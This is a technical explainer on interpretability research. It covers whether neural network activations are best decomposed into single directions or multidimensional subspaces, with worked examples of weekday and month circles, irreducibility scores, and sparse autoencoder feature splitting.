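# Multidimensional subspaces as units for decomposing neural network activations

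## Directions, subspaces and superposition

At each layer, a neural network computes a long list of numbers called its activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean. A single number rarely means anything on its own, so they look for larger units. The usual unit has been a direction, a line through the space of possible activations that represents one concept. A more recent proposal uses a small subspace, such as a plane, when a concept has structure that a single line cannot capture. Much of the early dispute between supporters of the two views was about the meaning of the word "linear".

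### Activations as points in space

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one activation vector per token at every layer. The vector has d entries, which are the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space, and d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer applies a linear map to the running vector, computes something from the result, and adds its output back in. This running total is called the residual stream. If we rotated the whole space and rotated every layer's matrices to match, the model's outputs would be exactly the same. The individual coordinates of the residual stream therefore have no special status, and researchers have to search for the directions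 that matter.

The projection of an activation vector x onto a direction v of length one is the dot product v·x, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It measures how far x extends along v. Projecting x onto a plane takes two dot products, one with each of two perpendicular directions of length one in the plane. These two numbers are the coordinates of the projection. A different perpendicular pair in the same plane gives different coordinates for the same projection, a property called rotation freedom.

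Principal component analysis (PCA) picks such directions from data. It subtracts the average from a collection of activation vectors, finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers often first notice a circle or a curve in a plot of the first few components. PCA ranks directions by variance, but a network may depend on a direction with little variance. Chris Olah warned in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that when the first components show a clean shape, it is tempting to dismiss the others as noise, although they may determine the correct distances between points.

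A plot also doesn't show whether the network uses the shape. Activation patching tests this. An experimenter runs a model on "Two days from Friday is" and saves the activation vector at one layer on the token "Friday", then runs the model on "Two days from Monday is" and replaces the vector at the same layer on "Monday" with the saved one. If the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday, the vector contained the information about which day it was. A subspace intervention replaces only the part of the vector that lies in a chosen subspace, such as a plane. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, used a variant that wrote the point for a different day into the plane and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the prompts, so that traces of the original day elsewhere in the vector could not interfere.

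### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis has two parts. First, each concept lies on a line, and the position along the line gives the concept's strength. Second, an activation vector is a sparse sum of vectors along such lines, so only a few of the many possible concepts contribute to it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote this sum as a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + …, where each W is a direction and each a is the strength of one feature. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Another argument for the hypothesis is that a typical layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept on a line in one step.

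A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. In superposition, a network uses nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, an active feature produces small nonzero projections onto the directions of other features. The network must tolerate this interference or filter it out. Sparsity limits interference because features that are rarely active are seldom active at the same time.

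Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. With dense features, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. This shows that superposition can happen in a network built for the purpose, but Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how much carried over to real networks.

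If features outnumber dimensions, no rotation of the coordinates will line them all up with the axes. The standard tool for this situation is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on activation vectors from the first. It multiplies x by an encoder matrix E with one row per atom, sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function), and so gets a list of coefficients, most of them zero. Then it multiplies those coefficients by a decoder matrix D, whose columns are the atoms, to rebuild x. Training adjusts E and D to minimise

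‖x − D·ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ · (number of non-zero coefficients)

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many atoms, and λ sets the balance between them. A raw count of atoms has no useful gradient for training, so researchers use a smoother penalty or keep only the k largest coefficients. To interpret an atom, they gather the passages on which its coefficient is largest and look for what the passages have in common. By July 2024 Anthropic had trained an SAE that resolved 13 million features.

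*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes any tool for decomposing activations as a hypothesis about how the activations arose. The hypothesis behind a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is that isolated directions are the right units, but an SAE will return directions whether or not the activations came from them.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week around a circle of radius one, in a plane inside its activation space, with equal steps of 360/7 (about 51.4) degrees. The last column of the table gives each day's projection onto a line in that plane tilted 10 degrees from the first axis.

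| Day | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Projection onto the tilted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.96 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.39 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 | 0.48 |

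The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. The tilted line gives each day a different value, but in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. It also spaces consecutive days unevenly, with 0.80 between Tuesday and Wednesday but only 0.15 between Thursday and Friday. No line can avoid these problems, because the days of the week form a cycle and a line has two ends.

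A single rotation moves every day forward by one, and computing it requires both coordinates. It maps (x, y) to (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y). Applying it to Sunday gives Monday, up to rounding.

If each day instead had its own perpendicular direction, any two days would be 1.41 apart. On the circle, Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday. With perpendicular directions, swapping the labels of Tuesday and Friday would not change the geometry, so the order of the days would be lost. This arrangement would also take seven dimensions, while the circle needs only two.

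In a middle case, seven directions point at the seven corners inside the plane. The angles between the directions preserve the order, but a list of seven named atoms leaves the angles out. Mendel (2024) made this point in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* about the weekday circles that Engels and colleagues had found in real models. He argued that the interesting part is that the days come in order, which plain superposition doesn't explain because it requires only that directions be nearly perpendicular. One reply noted that the full table of correlations between features fixes their arrangement up to an overall rotation. That is true, but it supports Mendel's argument, because the order is then in the table of correlations and not in the descriptions of the features.

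The circle has two kinds of dimension. Its span dimension is two, because it takes two directions to contain it, and its intrinsic dimension is one, because a single angle locates any point on it. A curve with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) also has an intrinsic dimension of one but spans four dimensions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish the two in their model of activations, and they admit that the word "manifold" for such curved shapes is "partly hope". Seven isolated points do not make a curve, so Olah suggested looking for intermediate values. If "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a continuous representation.

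### What "linear" means

In the first version of their paper, Engels and colleagues interpreted the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that all representations are one-dimensional lines, so they stated in the title that not all features are linear. In July 2024 Olah replied that his team's 2022 definition had caused the confusion by combining two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that features present together add up and a more intense version of a feature is the same vector made longer.

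The weekday plane meets both conditions, addition and scaling. The vector for Tuesday adds to whatever else is active, and doubling it gives a stronger Tuesday, still at 51.4 degrees. So a feature can be linear and still need two dimensions. Olah thought the claim that features add and scale was much deeper than the claim that they are one-dimensional. If multidimensional features exist, most interpretability work carries over with little change, but if addition and scaling fail, basic questions such as how to read a network's weights are open again. Engels and colleagues titled the published version of their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, and that usage has stuck. They dispute that every feature is one-dimensional but accept that features add.

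Yao, Li and Liu (2026) reach the same conclusion algebraically in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. An invertible linear map sends lines to lines and planes to planes, so both are legitimate objects for a linear theory. The same map can turn a circle into an ellipse. The claim that these days share a plane is therefore more robust than the claim that they form a circle, which presupposes a way of measuring lengths and angles.

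Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that some directions encode the presence of something, while others encode a value, such as the cosine of an angle. Doubling a cosine gives a different value, possibly one outside the range a cosine can take, rather than a stronger version of the same feature. For the weekday circle, this seems a reason to treat the two coordinates as one unit, since doubling both the cosine and the sine leaves the angle unchanged.

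Nonlinear features exist, at least in small networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, an older type than the transformer, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. In the largest network, with 1,024 units, each position in the sequence had its own subspace, and swapping the contents of that subspace changed the corresponding token every time. In the smallest, with 48 and 64 units, such swaps never worked. Those networks used the same directions for every position and distinguished the positions by scale, so no line or plane isolates a single position. An intervention that took scale into account worked 83% and 87% of the time. The result refutes the claim that networks learn only linear codes, but it is weak evidence about large language models,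 since even in these experiments the networks with spare capacity used subspaces.

### Superposition with subspaces

Engels and colleagues rewrote superposition to allow for features of more than one dimension. Their hypothesis is that the activation vector for an input t is

x(t) = Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ(t)

Here fᵢ(t) is a short list of numbers giving the value of feature i on that input, which is zero when the feature is inactive. Vᵢ is a matrix with d rows and one column for each number in the list, and it places the feature in its own subspace. For the weekdays, fᵢ(t) would be the pair (cos θ, sin θ) and Vᵢ would have two columns. If every list has length one, the formula reduces to the old hypothesis. Rotating the columns of Vᵢ and rotating fᵢ to compensate leaves the product unchanged, so the formula picks out a subspace but not the axes inside it.

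The hypothesis also requires that there be far more than d features, that each be active on only some inputs, and that features be statistically independent of one another wherever they are active together. The subspaces must be nearly orthogonal, so that the dot product of unit vectors from two different subspaces never exceeds some small δ in absolute value. Each feature must also be irreducible, meaning that no rotation and shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

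Fewer subspaces seem to fit in a space as their dimension grows. The number of single directions that fit is at least about e^(Cdδ²), with C a constant. For subspaces of up to D dimensions, Engels and colleagues prove that at least (1/D)·e^(Cdδ²/D²) fit. At D = 2 the exponent drops to a quarter, so if the constant were the same, a space guaranteed to fit e²⁰ directions (485 million) would be guaranteed to fit only about 74 planes. They infer that models will use multidimensional features only where a concept requires them. This inference is less certain than the numbers make it look, because the theorem gives only a minimum, so better packings may exist, and it assumes the worst case in which every feature has the full D dimensions.

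The irreducibility condition matters more in practice, and an experiment by Prieto and colleagues shows why. They trained a small autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Each word, including the twelve month names, was a separate on-or-off feature, so the input contained no two-dimensional feature for the month. The learned directions for the months still formed a circle in their first two principal components, because months close together in the calendar tend to appear in the same passages. With a wider bottleneck, the month directions became closer to perpendicular and the circle disappeared. A circle in a PCA plot can therefore come from one two-dimensional feature or from twelve correlated one-dimensional ones.

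## Telling one irreducible subspace from several co-active features

Interpretability researchers need a rule for telling a single two-dimensional feature from several correlated one-dimensional ones. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the weekday paper, proposed a rule that uses only the distribution of the feature's values.

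### The definition and its two scores

Run a model over a large sample of text and record a feature's value wherever the feature is active. The values of a two-dimensional feature form a cloud of points in a plane. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the cloud gives coordinates that split into two groups, a and b, whose joint distribution p(a, b) meets at least one of these conditions:

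- Separable: p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)
- Mixture: p(a, b) = w · p₁(a) · δ(b) + (1 − w) · p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

In a separable feature, a and b are independent. In a mixture, the inputs fall into two sets that have no feature values in common. In one set, which makes up a fraction w of the inputs, b is always zero (δ(b) is a distribution with all its weight there) and only a varies. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

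The breed of a dog is probably a mixture. A network could represent it with a one-hot code, which sets one breed's coordinate to 1 and all the others to 0, so no two breeds are ever active together. The latitude and longitude of a place are the standard example of a separable feature. Engels and colleagues did not want to count two independent numbers as one feature just because they always occur together.

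Real activations are noisy and never meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b), over all rotations

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that a reveals about b. It is zero when the two are independent, so a low score means a separable feature. The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε · √E[(v·f + c)²] ), over all v and c

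In a plane, v and c define a line, and |v·f + c| measures how far a point lies from it. The mixture index is the largest share of points, over all possible lines, that lie closer to the line than a small fraction ε of the typical distance. A high mixture index indicates a mixture. An irreducible feature should have a low mixture index and a high separability index.

In two dimensions, a rotation is a single angle. Engels and colleagues centre and rescale the cloud of points, try 1,000 angles, sort the points at each angle into a 40 by 40 grid, and compute the mutual information from the share of points in each cell. For the mixture index, they move the line by gradient descent for 10,000 steps. A plain count of points has no gradient, so they give the band a soft edge and gradually sharpen it. Features in real models often span more than two dimensions. For those, they average both scores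 over planes made of neighbouring principal components (first and second, second and third, and so on), which takes less computation than searching every rotation.

### Working the cases

The formulas give these scores for ideal shapes, with ε = 0.1 and the 40-by-40 grid:

| Shape | Separability index | Mixture index | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | 0 bits | 0.08 | separable |
| Evenly filled rectangle (an idealised latitude and longitude) | 0 bits | 0.11 | separable |
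| Two exclusive features on perpendicular axes, each active half the time | at most 1 bit | 0.5 | mixture |
| Seven equally common weekdays at the corners of a heptagon | about 2 bits | 0.29 | disputed |
| Uniform circle | about 2.5 bits | 0.22 | irreducible |

A Gaussian cloud is separable however stretched or tilted it is, because rotating it onto its long and short axes makes the coordinates independent. With two unrelated but mutually exclusive features, a non-zero value on one axis guarantees a zero on the other. The coordinates are therefore dependent, and the separability index alone could miss that the cloud consists of two features. The mixture index helps here because half of the points lie in a band along one axis. This index is higher for larger one-hot codes. For ten equally common breeds it is 0.9, because each breed's coordinate is zero for the other nine.

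On a circle of radius one, the typical distance from a line through the centre is √½, or about 0.71. The band extends a tenth of that, 0.071, to each side and holds (2/π)·arcsin(0.071), or about 4.5%, of the points. Changing c can shift the line towards the rim. When the line is 0.887 from the centre, the typical distance is √(0.5 + 0.887²), about 1.13, so the band is wider and runs from 0.774 out to the edge of the circle. The circle is nearly parallel to the band there, so the band holds arccos(0.774)/π, about 22%, of the points. The index takes the maximum, so a uniform circle scores 0.22.

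### Objections to a purely statistical test

That score is awkwardly high. In their appendix, Engels and colleagues rate a synthetic shape with 18% of its points in the band as unlikely to be a mixture and one with 26% as likely to be one. If they used the same ε there, a perfect circle falls between the two. They give no cut-off, but they use the scores to rank features against one another, which doesn't require one.

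The strict definition does worse, because it classifies the seven points on the ideal weekday circle as a mixture. Wednesday and Saturday have the same first coordinate, so they lie on a line that misses the other five days, and w = 2/7. Every finite set of points fails in the same way, because some line always passes through one point and misses the rest. Under the strict definition, then, only a feature with a continuum of values can be irreducible. The softened index instead treats reducibility as a matter of degree, and it falls from 0.29 to 0.22 as the seven points spread out into a full circle. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the degree may be subjective.

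The scores also depend on which texts the researcher sampled. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses a toy classifier of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. One layer might have a direction for colour and another for shape, but the same activations also fit a description with four object features, one active at a time. If the four kinds are equally common, their points form the corners of a square that is reducible in both ways. It is separable because colour and shape are independent, and it is a mixture with an index of 0.5 because each side holds half of the points. The definition gives no basis for choosing between these two lists of parts. If the sample contained only blue eggs and red cubes, colour and shape would be perfectly correlated and the cloud would shrink to two points on a line,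 even though the network was the same.

The last objection is that the scores don't measure what later layers do with the subspace, so a good score is no evidence that a model computes with it. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has circles for weekdays and months that both rank near the top on the two indices. But on questions such as "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 of 49 right for weekdays and 10 of 144 for months, about what guessing would give.

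### What a criterion based on use would add

Engels and colleagues sketched an alternative in an appendix. Given a set of prompts and a way of reading the model's answer, a subspace is a representation space if replacing only the activation vector's component in that subspace with the component from another prompt always produces the other prompt's answer. The whole activation space trivially qualifies, so the interesting case is a minimal representation space, for which no smaller subspace works. A representation space is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular representation spaces such that running the rest of the model on each part separately and adding the results gives the same answer as running it on both together.

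How a network uses its features could matter for latitude and longitude, for example. A network needs only latitude to decide whether one city lies north of another, but it needs both coordinates to compute the distance between them. The distribution of places can be identical in networks that do these two tasks, so the statistical test gives the same result for both, whereas a test of how each network uses the coordinates can tell them apart.

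Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to name the quadrant, such as north-west, in which one US city lies relative to another, and found the plane in which it represented the cities' coordinates. When they kept this plane and discarded the other dimensions of the embedding, over 90% of the total, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed the plane instead, accuracy fell to 22%, roughly chance for four quadrants. The network therefore depends on the plane, but the plane may still be reducible, because a quadrant is just a north–south answer combined with an east–west answer. Swapping one coordinate at a time would show whether the network uses the two coordinates separately.

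Engels and colleagues kept the statistical definition as their main one because a test of use needs prompts chosen in advance, which rules out searching a model for features nobody has thought of. There may also be more than one way to describe the same computation. The Alignment Forum post describes three accounts of how one small network performs modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). The first treated part of the network as multiplying sines and cosines, the second proposed piecewise linear approximations to squares, and the third found that it approximates a trigonometric integral. The post's author, who had earlier proposed the second account, argues that only toy models trained on algorithmic tasks have so far yielded features that are definitely the units of the computation. For a large language model, a test of use can show that the network depends on a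 subspace for a given task, but not that the subspace is a true unit of the computation.

### Two reasons why atoms are active together

Researchers usually encounter this problem when some of a sparse autoencoder's atoms are active together far more often than chance would predict. These atoms may span a single irreducible subspace, or they may represent separate features that tend to occur together.

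An autoencoder's atoms can be active together for two reasons. One is that they are pieces of a single object. Suppose a network represents the time of the week as a point on a circle, and the autoencoder covers the circle with several atoms. Rebuilding a point between Tuesday and Wednesday requires the atoms on both sides, so they would be active together in any text that mentions late Tuesday evening, because of how the dictionary divided the circle. The other reason is that the atoms represent different concepts that writers tend to mention together. "December" and "Christmas" share many passages, but an insurance contract can mention December without referring to Christmas.

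Counting how often atoms are active together isn't enough to distinguish one irreducible subspace from several co-active features. The pairwise couplings of an Ising model are a more refined measure, but they aren't enough either, because both cases can produce a strong coupling. Atoms in the same irreducible subspace can also look like exclusive features, as with atoms on opposite sides of the weekday circle, which never need to be active together. Methods that partition activation space can also put truly exclusive features into one subspace.

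In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah acknowledged that any multidimensional feature can probably be rewritten as a collection of one-dimensional ones. Besides continuity, he suggested checking whether the subspace has a privileged basis, a set of one-dimensional features that describe it particularly naturally. A subspace for colour and shape has an obvious one, but a circle of hours or days does not, because any pair of perpendicular axes describes it equally well. This favours treating the circle as one feature.

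A more direct approach is to change the text. If two concepts merely occur together, removing the passages that link them should weaken their geometric relation. The relation between the months did not weaken.

### Rings from the statistics of text

A word-embedding model is much simpler than a language model. It gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from how often pairs of words appear near each other, so it never answers a question about the calendar. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that such a model still places the months on a ring, and they proved why. Their measure of association between words i and j is

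M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. Suppose that for months this depends only on the gap between them, so that January and February have the same value as November and December. Each row of the twelve-by-twelve table is then the row above it, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines, and the embedding model approximately learns the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If θ is the time of year, the first two coordinates of a month are proportional to (cos θ, sin θ), which gives a circle. The next two are proportional to (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), usually with a smaller radius.

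Karkada and colleagues then deleted every month–month co-occurrence from the statistics of English Wikipedia and trained 1,000-dimensional embeddings on the rest. The months still formed a ring in the right order because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the ring, while the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. In the proof, the time of year is a hidden variable that shifts the frequency of many words. The corresponding eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so deleting the 144 month–month entries barely changes them.

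This result shows that a ring can appear in a model that does not use it, so a ring alone is weak evidence of a circular computation. But it also weakens the idea that the month ring is just a by-product of twelve correlated features. A single cyclic quantity, the time of year, produces the correlations, and many words carry some information about it. "A two-dimensional feature for the time of year" and "many words with seasonal statistics" may well be two descriptions of the same fact. Karkada and colleagues note that their theory does not fully cover language models, which use context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is the month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

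*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to any symmetry group, meaning any set of transformations, such as rotations, that can be combined and undone. If the co-occurrence statistics stay the same when a group's transformations act on the words, the entries of the group's irreducible representations give the embedding's coordinates. For the months, the transformations are shifts along the calendar, and the predicted circles matched the real embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, against 0.35 after shuffling the labels. For the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords, which matched at 0.98. The theory places stars and other celestial objects on a sphere, but the result there was much noisier, with a match of only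 0.55 for embeddings trained on four astronomy books totaling 131,000 tokens.

In group theory, "irreducible" instead describes a subspace that the transformations map into itself and that contains no smaller nonzero subspace with the same property. A month embedding with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) divides into two such planes, because a shift along the calendar rotates each plane separately. The statistical definition of Engels and colleagues favours one four-dimensional feature, because a month's position in the first plane determines its position in the second, so the two are far from independent. A researcher who calls a subspace irreducible has to state which sense applies.

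The geometry depends on the network's capacity as well as on correlations in the text. In a simpler experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on twelve artificial features with circular correlations. The autoencoders arranged the features in a ring with fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs with six to ten, and each in its own perpendicular direction with twelve. Related features can share a small space because the interference between them helps reconstruction. In the Wikipedia experiment, the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled.

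Prieto and colleagues suggest asking whether a shape mirrors the patterns of joint activity in the data, as their month ring does. A network trained on modular addition also forms circles, but each pair of numbers appears only once in its data, so no two numbers occur together more often than chance. Only the task can explain those circles. When they kept just the sine and cosine coordinates of this network, accuracy fell from 100% to 94%, and when they removed those coordinates it fell to 3%. The cause is harder to identify for weekdays and months in a large language model, because the text has circular correlations and some prompts call for circular arithmetic. Both may contribute, and the shape alone can't show how much each does.

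### A theory of atomic features

A paper of October 2026 makes the boldest case for one-dimensional features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from a single postulate, that the activation vector for every input x is

f(x) = A·z(x)

The columns of A are M fixed directions, and z(x) is a list of their non-negative strengths, at most K of which are non-zero. These atomic features are hypothetical features of the model itself, whereas the atoms of a sparse autoencoder are the directions found in training. The postulate also requires that no combination of up to 2K of the directions nearly cancels out, so that the activation vector determines the strengths.

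The first theorem concerns uniqueness. If the inputs use every set of K features in sufficiently varied proportions, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity reproduces the activations exactly, none does so with fewer than K features per input, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K features on some input. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers the realistic case of a sparse autoencoder that is too small and trained on a particular body of text. With the right sparsity, it still recovers an atomic feature whose frequency p satisfies p ≥ C·T(m), where m is the number of atoms, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features rarer than the m most common, and C is a constant. A third theorem extends this to hierarchies, in which a parent feature such as "food" is active whenever a child such as "potatoes" is. AI systems proved the final versions of the theorems, and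 the proof checker Lean verified them.

If the theory is right, larger autoencoders should keep most of what smaller ones found, and autoencoders trained on different texts should overlap. Peng and colleagues tested both predictions on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-atom dictionary had a close match in every larger one. Between dictionaries trained on different texts, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. This is good evidence that many learned directions are stable. The theory also predicts that a parent feature that disappears as the dictionary grows should return in a still larger one. Peng and colleagues found such features, but the features no longer disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had the same sparsity setting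 as the largest, so too strict a limit on active atoms may have caused the disappearance.

The theory's recovery principle assumes that every feature is sometimes active without any given other one, since nothing in the data could separate two features that always occur together. It also assumes that the strengths of the active features can take any combination of values. A cosine and a sine don't meet this condition because each nearly determines the other, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a feature that traces a circle. The postulate is stricter. Any three directions in one plane have a combination that cancels to zero, so seven atomic directions, one for each weekday, could not share a plane if inputs can have two or more active features. The theory must explain the rings in some other way.

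Peng and colleagues propose that correlated strengths alone can produce such curved structures. They gave one of the embedding models the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" and took the strengths of twelve month-related atoms, ignoring their directions. The first principal components of the strengths showed a curved structure like that of the raw embeddings. Eight colour-related atoms gave a similar result for a set of colours. They chose the atoms by inspection, which is reasonable for an illustration. However, both hypotheses predict these results, because the autoencoder computes the strengths from the embedding. If the model held the date as a point on a circle, the atoms covering that circle would overlap with their neighbours, and the strengths would also trace a ring.

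The atoms' directions offer a better test. Peng and colleagues attribute clusters of similar directions to "molecules", learned atoms that blend several atomic features because the dictionary is too small or its sparsity limit too strict. With a larger dictionary and a looser limit, the directions in such clusters should become less similar. In a group of atoms that respond to words beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity between pairs did fall, from 0.144 with 32,768 atoms in the dictionary to 0.008 with 131,072. The month directions in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder also spread apart when it had more room. If the weekday or month atoms did the same, the case for separate one-dimensional features would be strong. If the extra atoms instead lay in the same plane, at angles between the old ones, the plane would be the better unit.

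## How ordinary sparse autoencoders split a multidimensional feature

The weekday circle has two coordinates, but a sparse autoencoder usually spreads it over many atoms, each of which responds to a few neighbouring days. Researchers call this feature splitting. Engels and colleagues reproduced it with synthetic points on a single circle. An autoencoder with two atoms activated both on every point. It also needed a constant offset, because coefficients cannot be negative and two atoms alone can reach only the wedge between them. An autoencoder with ten atoms spread them around the circle and activated only some on each point. Because of rotation freedom, no single direction had a meaning of its own.

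### Covering a subspace with single directions

Take a feature that fills d_i dimensions, and consider its values at distance t from the origin. Suppose the autoencoder may activate at most k atoms for this feature on any input, and must rebuild every value to within an error ε. If k is at least d_i, then d_i perpendicular atoms can do this exactly, provided that coefficients can be negative. For smaller k, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a lower bound on the number of atoms N:

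N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d_i − k)/k)

The constant C depends on d_i, on k and on how widely the feature's values spread, but not on ε.

For a circle with one active atom per input, the number of atoms needed grows in inverse proportion to the allowed error (an exponent of 1). Scaling an atom reaches every point on its line through the origin, so a point at distance t from the origin and angle φ from the line has an error of t·sin φ. Keeping the error within 10% of t requires φ to be at most 5.7 degrees. Each line then covers an 11.5-degree arc at each end, so 16 lines cover the circle. Keeping the error within 1% takes 158 lines. If coefficients cannot be negative, each atom covers only one end, and the circle takes 32 atoms for 10% and 315 for 1%. With two active atoms per input, three directions 120 degrees apart reconstruct every point exactly.

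The bound rises quickly with dimension. For a feature that fills six dimensions, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 with one active atom, by 4 with two, and by 2 with three.

The proof compares areas. Any k atoms span a subspace, and the points of the sphere within ε of it form a thin band whose area is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(d_i − k). There are at most k·N^k ways to choose up to k of the N atoms, and so at most k·N^k bands. Together the bands must cover a patch of fixed area, so N^k must grow at least as fast as (t/ε)^(d_i − k). Taking the k-th root gives the bound.

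The bound assumes what Dalili and Mahdavi call local richness, meaning that the feature takes every value in some small region of the sphere. Seven isolated weekdays don't meet this assumption, and seven atoms can reconstruct them exactly. The curve (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) doesn't meet it either, because the curve is one-dimensional even though it spans four dimensions. With one active atom, a number of atoms proportional to t/ε is enough to cover this curve, whereas the bound for a feature that fills the sphere in four dimensions is proportional to (t/ε)³. For curved features such as the month ring, the bound can therefore greatly overstate the number of atoms needed if d_i is the dimension of the feature's span.

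Real activations also contain noise and other features. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to this case by adding the noise and interference to ε, but k then counts the atoms active on an input for all features together. For a plane, the extended bound applies only to a dictionary that activates a single atom per input, and autoencoders used in practice activate dozens. The argument therefore matters in practice only if so few atoms can be active that a feature gets fewer than d_i of them.

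Dalili and Mahdavi showed this with synthetic activations, each the sum of four features from a known set of 256, where each feature had between 1 and 16 dimensions. They trained TopK autoencoders, which keep only the largest coefficients (here 64 or 32), and counted the atoms that made up 90% of each feature's reconstruction.

| Dimensions of the feature | Atoms, 64 active | Atoms, 32 active | Variance explained, 64 active | Variance explained, 32 active |
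|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% | 47.1% |

Most entries are close to two atoms per dimension, which is what a basis needs if each direction has one atom for positive values and one for negative. The exception is the 16-dimensional features with 32 active atoms, which split into hundreds of pieces while the autoencoder still reconstructed less than half of their variance. The four-dimensional features did not split under the same budget. The covering argument therefore explains well why large features split under a tight budget, but it is a poor explanation for the splitting of a weekday plane.

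### Why an L1 penalty rewards extra directions

The covering bound describes what a dictionary can do, but training may lead to a different solution. Many autoencoders use an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, instead of counting active atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi show that this penalty favours extra directions even when the existing ones already span the subspace.

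If a point lies at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between two perpendicular atoms, the atoms can rebuild it perfectly with coefficients of 0.71 each. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 shrinks both coefficients to 0.61, and the loss (half the squared error plus the penalty) is 0.131. Adding a third atom in the point's direction lowers the loss to 0.095, with a single coefficient of 0.9. The third atom lowers the loss because the penalty grows with the sum of the coefficients, which is 1.41 for a perfect reconstruction with the original atoms but only 1 with the new one.

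The general result follows the same logic. If λ is less than t/√d_i, adding any direction in the subspace to a perpendicular basis strictly lowers the average loss, unless that direction is a basis atom or its opposite. Spare atoms that start as duplicates of basis atoms don't stay duplicates, since an arbitrarily small rotation of one of them lowers the loss. The result holds for planes as well as large subspaces, so it includes the weekday case, which the covering argument misses.

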